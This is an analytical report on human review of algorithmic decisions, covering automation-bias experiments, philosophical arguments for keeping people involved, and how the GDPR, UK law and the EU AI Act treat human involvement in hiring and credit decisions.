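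In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

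About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which tool they had, warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The fair tool was no more influential than the generic one, so the warning made no measurable difference to how far people followed the advice. Professionals working without AI favoured women. Those with the fair tool showed no such preference, and those with the generic tool were biased against women. The fair tool did not remove the bias over nationality.

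These professionals often overrode the tool's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the tool. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to rely on an algorithm as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the professionals were no better at resisting discriminatory advice. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic tool, because it predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one in the researchers' checks. An employer who rewards recruiters for good hires creates a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research for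 the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

People can also defer selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied public-sector decisions in the Netherlands by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants showed no general tendency to trust an algorithm over a human expert, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a further study of 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

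Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches also requires an agreed right answer, which may not exist in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's main AI law, points out that a tool's supplier and the employer using it may interpret fairness differently. If they disagree about which applicants deserved an interview, they will also disagree about how many errors the tool made and how many the hiring manager caught. The analysis concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias has affected a decision.

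### Testing the remedies

Better design can raise accuracy without making people good reviewers. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a second experiment, which varied how members of the public saw and used risk scores, this time for loans as well as pretrial release. In almost every version, participants' predictions were more accurate than unaided ones. But participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's in any version, or adjust how much they relied on the score to match its performance, and racial bias in their use of it persisted throughout.

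One common proposal is that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this for every question, but in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether physicians would have made more of these mistakes without judging first. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Judging first may still be worthwhile for the hiring manager, since it makes her read the application, but there is not yet good evidence that it makes decisions much more accurate.

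Explanations help reviewers less than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see exactly how much a tool had marked an applicant down for being a woman, but the tool still shifted their choices.

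Citations are also a kind of explanation, and they seem to make both good and bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was right and a physician was wrong, the physician adopted its answer 76.9 per cent of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34 per cent if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The second comparison rests on few cases, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so the harder questions may also have been the ones with convincing citations, but the gap is still too big to ignore. A hiring manager who sees "red: lacks required certificate", with a link to a page about the certificate, may stop looking for an equivalent foreign one.

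People with general training in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the others received recommendations without those errors. All the doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations. Those given the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

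A warning attached to the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases, again with serious errors planted in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the chatbot's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell which of them worked. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so any help it gave came from using more machines to check the first one. The light will stay green if all the models make the same mistake, such as undervaluing a particular foreign qualification.

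In a hiring study, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those used in workplace bias training. Taking it before screening CVs appeared to make people up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about a job's status. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies another trial, not a company-wide programme.

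None of these experiments tested a rule that reviewers must give written reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding. The CORA experiment came closest by requiring physicians to rate whether each citation supported the answer before making a final decision. The physicians did this and still gave up correct answers, which suggests that rating the evidence does not ensure that reviewers question it. Requiring written reasons might make reviewers think harder, or they might soon fall back on stock phrases.

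There is little direct evidence that lighter workloads help reviewers catch more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, though the resulting estimates appeared to be further from the truth. The sample had shrunk too much for a formal test. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, people checking AI marking preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses instead of checking every answer, but the workshops did not measure whether they caught more errors that way. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An employer that halves the hiring manager's queue is therefore relying mostly on common sense,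 which is reasonable if she has 15 seconds for each application but much less so if she already has ten minutes.

### From experiments to workplaces

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, and several planted errors in a third or half of the cases. At work, a tool might be right 19 times out of 20 for months. The radiologists came to trust a fake product after only ten correct suggestions, so long periods of good performance could make people less watchful than any experiment has shown. But a professional at work may know how the tool tends to behave, can ask a colleague, and may have to deal with the consequences of the decision. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how well reviewers catch mistakes at work, and percentages from one setting are not a reliable estimate for another employer.

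People in real workplaces can also do the opposite and often reject an algorithm's recommendations. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in pretrial decisions in 2011. According to Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, the score recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90 per cent of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose slightly, to 35 per cent, and then drifted back towards its earlier level. The judges were plainly not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but the release rate doesn't show whether they were right to override them so often.

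*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a medical chatbot in actual use, comparing doctors' notes from consultations with and without its help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But the comparison did not measure how often doctors caught a wrong suggestion, and the notes would also have looked alike if doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

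An employer needs to compare the decisions of its reviewers alone, its tool alone and the two together. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method for making that comparison from experiments or existing records. To include applicants the tool rejected, the employer could interview a random sample of them. But if 5 per cent of those rejections were wrong, 100 extra interviews would find only about five wrongly rejected people, too few to tell whether the hiring manager catches 30 per cent of the tool's mistakes or 60 per cent.

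## Why insist on human participation if the algorithm decides better?

An employer that compares its hiring manager, its screening tool and the two together might find that the tool does best alone. If all that matters is who gets an interview, the employer should remove the manager and spend the money on improving the tool. Anyone who still wants a person involved needs another reason, and different reasons call for different kinds of involvement. The employer could involve a person in every decision, or only when an applicant asks. Or the public could control the tool's rules through laws and regulators, without anyone reviewing individual applications.

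### The case against a human requirement

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds that none of the main justifications for entitling people to a human decision works in general. He writes mostly about government decisions, such as bail and welfare, but he thinks machines can plausibly make decisions that come up often and leave enough records to predict from, including hiring decisions.

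Preferring human judgement can lead to worse decisions. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city went back to human judgement under pressure from the community, though its success rate was far lower.

The hardest case for Huq's view comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost out on federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should be entitled to have such a person review their case. Huq replies that any system will get some cases wrong, so we should ask whether the system that classified her was flawed. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which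 means accepting that they will convict some innocent people. A right to human review that helps Taylor also changes the outcomes for everyone else who uses it, and may increase the total number of errors.

Huq's evidence comes from the justice system. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places. According to one study he cites, a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. This is an imperfect test, because there is no agreed right sentence and more variation doesn't prove that sentences got worse. Huq also cites two studies of work closer to the hiring manager's job. Probation officers in these studies could override a risk score,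 and their overrides made the predictions less accurate.

Limiting review to people who complain would not necessarily avoid this problem, because the people with the best complaints are not always the ones who make them. Huq expects money, education and social class to predict who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, a plain-language version of his argument, gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers are easily persuaded, they raise the grades and the error rate rises. Huq also rejects a narrower right to review for people who only just missed the threshold, because reversing a correct decision harms someone else. In hiring, that would be whoever loses the interview place.

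He also does not accept that people always find human decisions more dignified. A stranger who ranks you in a few minutes may take a dislike to you, and some people would rather have a machine assess their failings. He suspects that the preference for human decisions is partly a habit that later generations won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, suggests that public preferences may shift towards machines.

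Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Such a decision comes from a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets the industry's common standards of performance. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that about 70 per cent of applicants given a 70 per cent chance of success do succeed. Huq leaves open what privacy, equality and due process would add. To enforce the right, auditors would inspect the code and test how the tool behaves, and developers would fix any faults the auditors found. Correcting the tool would help everyone like Taylor, including those who never complained.

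### Better at what?

If the only reason to require human review is to catch errors, the requirement becomes harder to defend as tools improve, because a reviewer needs to make fewer wrong overrides to do net harm. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. Experiments have since found some, which strengthens his case, because a reviewer who follows a tool's bad advice provides little protection against its errors.

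Whether an algorithm decides better than a person depends on what the employer measures. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, an employer might want someone who will calm a quarrelsome team, but have records only of how long past employees stayed. A tool trained on those records will predict who will stay. It may do this more accurately than the hiring manager, but she was trying to judge who would calm the team.

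Huq accepts a version of this point. He considers machines unsuitable when what matters can't be measured, even indirectly, or when a decision has an ethical component. That is a large exception, since choosing what counts as a good employee is partly an ethical matter. But if the tool predicts the wrong thing, the employer needs to change what it predicts or leave the whole decision to a person, rather than add a reviewer at the end.

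### Treating people as individuals

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends human judgement on grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains that a model gives the same result to everyone who shares the same recorded features. More detailed records make the groups smaller, but the model still bases each person's result on what happened to others like them. A human reviewer can look at information the model never received and consider mitigating circumstances in ways the model cannot.

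Suppose an applicant has lost three jobs in two years because all three employers closed. The tool has learned that people who change jobs frequently tend to leave, so it marks her red. A hiring manager who reads about the closures in her covering letter can see that the usual inference doesn't apply, even if nobody at the company has considered such a case before.

The developer can add closures to the tool's list of features once somebody has noticed them. Binns describes a similar adjustment, in which a model gives more credit for an exam score if the candidate sat the exam in a second language. But some later applicant will have another circumstance that isn't on the list.

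Language models pose a more serious problem because, unlike the models in Binns's earlier paper, they don't work from a fixed set of features. They can read the whole letter and respond to the closures without anyone having listed them. If individual justice only requires noticing unusual facts, a machine may do this better than a hiring manager with 15 seconds for each application. This defence of human judgement may therefore also weaken as systems improve, unless individual justice requires something more that only a person can do. The most plausible candidate is deciding that a fact ought to count when no rule or precedent requires it, and taking responsibility for the exception, which makes the argument partly about accountability.

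People also generalise, as when a manager distrusts frequent job changes because of employees she remembers. Huq thinks this is often reasonable for prediction, but he sees a difference when the aim is to establish what somebody did. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, from another room, can sensibly bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different sort of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if it had been showing one.

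This matters when companies discipline workers. Suppose nine in ten workers with a certain shift pattern have stolen stock. An employer that dismisses a worker because he has that pattern has only the same kind of evidence as the owner, and would dismiss him whether or not he had stolen anything. He can fairly demand evidence of what he himself did, though he may not need a person to weigh it, since software can examine a record of his actions. An applicant has a weaker complaint when an employer uses other people's careers to estimate how she will perform, because the employer is not judging something she has already done.

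Generalisation can also be unfair when people start from unequal positions. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that under structural injustice, algorithms operating alone are too crude in how they model which cases are relevantly alike. Two applicants may have identical gaps in their records, one because of travel and the other because employers in her town wouldn't hire people like her. A good reviewer with the relevant information could tell them apart, if she didn't share those employers' prejudices.

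The same freedom lets a reviewer treat similar people differently. Philosophers trace both sides of this problem to Aristotle, who wanted like cases treated alike but also thought that some human matters don't fit general rules. Binns acknowledges this tension and warns that applying human judgement unevenly can create new inequities. If the hiring manager reads 100 rejected applications closely and skims 1,100, only those 100 applicants get individual justice. If she chooses which to read closely by the quality of the opening sentence, confident writers get most of her attention.

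Taken literally, individual justice calls for a person in every decision, but a hiring manager who spends a few seconds on each applicant isn't considering anyone individually. Human review on request suits large volumes better, because the applicant can point to a fact the tool missed and the reviewer can spend half an hour on it. But this brings back Huq's worry about who asks for review, so the employer would also need to look for unusual cases among applicants who don't ask.

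### Somebody who has to answer for it

When an algorithm's decision wrongs someone, a person or an organisation has to answer for the harm, because the algorithm can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its job. Greater accuracy doesn't remove this need. If employers use a tool on a million applications and it wrongly rejects one in a thousand, a thousand people still have a grievance.

Many of the choices that lead to a rejection are made by people other than the reviewer whose name is on it, even though she seems the obvious person to answer for it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that accountability requires an explanation of how different people's choices contributed to the result. Complex systems make those contributions easy to hide, and putting one employee at the end of the process can hide them further. In *The Flaws of Policies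 Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that public-sector rules requiring human oversight let software vendors and government agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms cause.

The best argument for keeping the named reviewer is that when responsibility is spread over twenty people, it can end up belonging to none of them. A rejected applicant can't easily question a developer's engineers, a purchasing committee and a director who has since left. But the employer could solve this by naming someone who answers for the whole tool and has the authority to withdraw it, keeping records of who made each important choice, and assigning somebody to respond to applicants' complaints. None of this requires a person to approve each rejection. Individual approval may still make sense when a decision, such as dismissing a worker, is grave enough that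 someone should take responsibility for it before it takes effect.

### Power that people can check

Even if a screening tool is accurate and its owner accepts full responsibility for it, Lazar thinks people may have grounds for complaint because the owner has power over them. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. In his account, good ends alone do not justify using this power, except perhaps when the stakes are overwhelming. Its use must also follow proper procedures, with limits, consistent rules and a way to challenge it. The people who exercise it also need the right to do so, which they generally gain when those subject to the power authorise them, typically through democratic processes.

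People must also be able to tell whether power meets these conditions. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. He can't prove he was appointed, so his order gives you no more reason to obey than a stranger's would. The town failed to give him the authority it intended because it kept his appointment secret.

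Lazar concludes that those who use algorithms to exercise power must be able to explain them to any reasonably competent citizen. They owe this explanation mainly to the political community and only partly to the person a decision affects, so it will usually cover the decision system rather than each result. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from and whether it treats relevantly similar people alike. They also need to know how fragile its results are. If a trivial change to an application would reverse the decision, or if engineers picked one model arbitrarily from several that performed equally well, the applicant's result may have depended on chance.

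Lazar's public-sector example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians notices that they had been overpaid benefits. A class action revealed that it worked by averaging people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it had no right to apply. His corporate example is online copyright. Governments leave much of the enforcement to platforms, which avoid liability if they promptly remove pirated material. This gives platforms a reason to remove too much, and when they do, they effectively rewrite copyright law without authorisation.

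A good objection, drawn from Huq's work, is that human decisions are often just as opaque. Courts may refuse to hear an appeal and give no reason, and an ordinary defendant may find a criminal trial as baffling as any algorithm. Secretive people would fail Lazar's standard too, so it doesn't favour them over machines. The difference is scale. A prejudiced hiring manager can keep an applicant out of one company, but if hundreds of employers use the same tool, one supplier's choice about what counts as fair can affect her chances at all of them.

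A company may also reply that it doesn't need the public's permission to choose its own staff. Lazar accepts that some decisions belong entirely to the person who makes them, such as whom to befriend. Hiring is only partly that kind of decision, because discrimination law already limits it. But a shop that ranks 30 applicants with a spreadsheet has less to justify than a supplier that screens millions.

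Perhaps a good record is enough to justify using an algorithm. People take medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. Lazar compares a person who understands her choices with one who follows a horoscope and happens to do well, and says the second is less self-determining. But a well-tested tool doesn't succeed by luck, so the comparison doesn't fully support his argument. A stronger objection to the medicine analogy is that patients and doctors largely agree on what a medicine should do, whereas a hiring tool contains choices about fairness and merit that people dispute. Testing can show that the tool carries out those choices reliably, but the public can't object to the choices unless it can see them.

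This argument supports public control over the rules and a way for affected people to bring a challenge when the system breaks those rules. It gives little support to involving a person in every decision, because a hiring manager can't explain the supplier's choices to the public, and her approval doesn't authorise them.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry even if a company publishes its rules, answers for its mistakes and decides more accurately than any manager. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and cooperation. We tend not to notice this dependence because we have never seen it disappear. If AI takes over the work, institutions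 lose a reason to look after people, and people lose some of their leverage over institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues see the closest existing parallel in the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue. Because it needs less tax from its citizens, it can be less attentive to them. They expect something similar if governments come to depend on taxing AI profits. They also expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that hand more control to AI. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

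Unlike the argument from accuracy, this one gets stronger as systems improve, because a better system leaves less need for people. But it doesn't straightforwardly support keeping the hiring manager, because an employer that needs only her click doesn't depend on her judgement and can replace her with anyone willing to click. If the law required her approval for rejections, reviewers acting together would have some leverage, because they could stop rejections by refusing to sign. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about soldiers and officials, whose ability to refuse orders restrains governments.

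"Gradual Disempowerment" lists mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among possible remedies but says such limits on AI will probably be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a requirement sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that impose it may fall behind those that don't. The paper gives more weight to measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and to building faster and more representative democratic processes. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence it describes.

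In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) challenges the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, accusing them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. In their scenario, he says, every feedback loop makes matters worse and people slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects that conflict and organised resistance will change the course of events, and borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

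Jedlička is right that people often fight back, and a forecast that leaves this out is too simple. But strikes and boycotts work because somebody needs the workers or the customers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink. Both papers rely on theory and historical comparison, which can't establish how much leverage people will keep.

An employer that replaces its hiring manager with an algorithm has almost no effect on how much companies in general depend on people. If it kept her, it would bear the whole cost, while any benefit would be spread across society. If preserving that dependence is a good reason to keep people in such jobs, legislators and unions will have to act on it, because individual employers have little incentive to.

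## What do laws require of human involvement?

Laws deal with human involvement in two main ways. The EU's GDPR gives people extra protection only when a company makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use certain high-risk systems to arrange human oversight, even if a person makes every final decision. An employer that adds a hiring manager to its process can therefore reduce its duties under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. Newer rules in Britain, California and the EU's platform economy draw on one or both approaches.

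### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to a 1978 French law, which barred court decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive applied the idea more widely, and it became Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects, such as cancelling a contract, or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of what the article is meant to cover: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers rejections that an employer's screening tool sends without human involvement.

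A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

An ordinary employer will struggle to use any of these grounds. European data protection authorities doubt that consent in employment is freely given, because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. Necessity is also hard to show. In 2017 guidelines, the authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need to sift them automatically, but the employer in the hiring example has only 2,000 applications and a manager who could read them.

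The same guidelines rule out token review. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If the hiring manager confirms every red label without looking at the applications, the decisions are still solely automated.

National data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo links a fine of €825 million against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

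### When the score is the decision

Many companies buy a score from another business and have their own staff decide how to act on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The person asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information, and that the lender made the decision.

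The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost every instance. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would owe them none because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects to the decision.

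After this ruling, a company can't rely on merely having a person at the end of the process. A score is more than advice if a bank clerk routinely refuses loans because of it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring manager who follows nearly every red label. But the Court did not say how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement can also mean that the tool is usually right, so a court would have to find out what else the manager considered.

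The ruling also applies more easily to some software suppliers than to others. SCHUFA kept its own database and sold scores to many lenders, so it was responsible for its own use of the data. A supplier that scores applicants on an employer's instructions usually doesn't have that responsibility, so the employer answers for the decision.

### What a company gains by naming a reviewer

The employer could let the tool reject the 1,200 applicants it marks red and accept the duties in Article 22, but it would need one of the three legal grounds, which it may not have. If 5 per cent of those applicants asked for a person to look again (the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal), the employer would have 60 cases to review, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each.

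If the hiring manager instead spent two minutes on each of the 1,200 applications, or 40 hours in total, and had the authority to change the result, the decisions would probably fall outside Article 22. Confirming each label in 15 seconds would take her only five hours, and the employer could still tell applicants that a manager had made the decision.

The 15-second review is the cheapest option and does the least for applicants. It is probably also unlawful, because the human involvement isn't meaningful and the employer has no legal ground for making automated decisions. But applicants don't know how long the reviewer took, and the employer is the first to judge whether her involvement counted. Unless someone outside the company checks, the employer can get away with a false claim of human involvement.

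Oddly, Article 22 can also give applicants fewer rights when employers are careful. If a hiring manager reads an application properly but makes the wrong decision, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest it. The applicant would have had that right if the employer had admitted that the tool made the decision and had relied on consent or a contract. Other protections still apply, including discrimination law and the right to see and correct personal data.

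### Britain removes most of the ban

The UK still has separate rules for decisions made without human involvement, but it has changed those rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company no longer needs a person's consent, or a contract that makes the decision necessary, before it lets software make a significant decision about them, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result.

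Britain has put into legislation a test that the EU leaves to guidelines and courts. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on which kinds of case do or don't count as meaningful involvement, and these regulations could close loopholes or create new ones.

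Software sometimes only applies a decision that a person has already made. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026, gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the others. The ICO considers this a human decision. But if a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive property, the system makes the decision. By the same logic, an employer that automatically rejects lorry drivers without a licence has probably made that decision itself, while a tool that assesses how well each applicant fits the job makes its own decision.

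The guidance sets criteria for the reviewer's authority, training and attention, and requires the reviewer to be involved before the decision applies to anyone. In its example, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank must offer customers that later review as a safeguard, but can't use it as proof that a person took part in the original decision. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either.

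The British rules protect people less on paper, but they also give companies less reason to pretend that people decide. An EU employer that admits its tool makes the decisions may be admitting that it broke the law, whereas a British employer can keep using the tool if it informs applicants and reviews their cases on request. The British employer would still save some work by falsely claiming that a person was involved, because human involvement would remove those duties. The change is too recent to show whether employers have become more candid.

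### The EU considers its own changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would rewrite the opening of Article 22, which now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's text would instead let companies make such decisions only in those three situations. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

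Turning the right in Article 22 into a permission would change less than it seems, because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it everywhere else. Yet Rijo thinks the Commission was trying to undo the view that the article is a ban.

The change to the necessity requirement matters more. At present, a rejected applicant can argue that the employer had no need to automate, because its hiring manager could have read the applications. The Commission's wording would defeat that argument and make it easier for the employer to openly let its tool decide. The applicant would then have a right to human intervention and to contest the decision, which she would not get if the employer successfully passed off a token review as a real one. Whether applicants would be better off depends on how often employers now fake human review, and on how well they would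 treat people who asked for it.

National governments negotiate through the Council of the EU, whose drafts have differed on this point. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), from February, left out the Commission's changes to Article 22. In its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed the deletions because they preserved important safeguards. But by May the looser approach to necessity had returned, in the preamble to the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under that text, the fact that a person could make a decision would not stop a company from automating it.

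The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), combined the two approaches. It restored the wording of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but kept the looser approach to necessity in the preamble. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to choose the least intrusive one. The draft also kept the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

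The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last round of changes strengthened the protection of trade secrets and added a Commission report on the burden on small companies. Nothing in that account suggests a new compromise on Article 22. The June wording is therefore a reasonable guide to the Council's position on automated decisions, but not a certain one, because the text went through further drafts before October.

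Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament adopts its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the position should come in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, though the German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of a prior impact study rather than automated decisions. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. For now, Article 22 still applies in its existing form.

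### Oversight as a duty: the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Its human oversight rules cover systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes tools that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, inform decisions about promotion or dismissal, or assess people's creditworthiness. For private insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. If a European insurer used software like Cigna's to reject claims, the software might therefore fall outside the list.

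Article 14 is mainly about design. The developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

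The developer can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. How much the developer must do depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer of the hiring tool might show which parts of an application led to a red label, warn that poor sound makes interview transcripts unreliable, and include a "keep" button that puts an applicant on the interview list.

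Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

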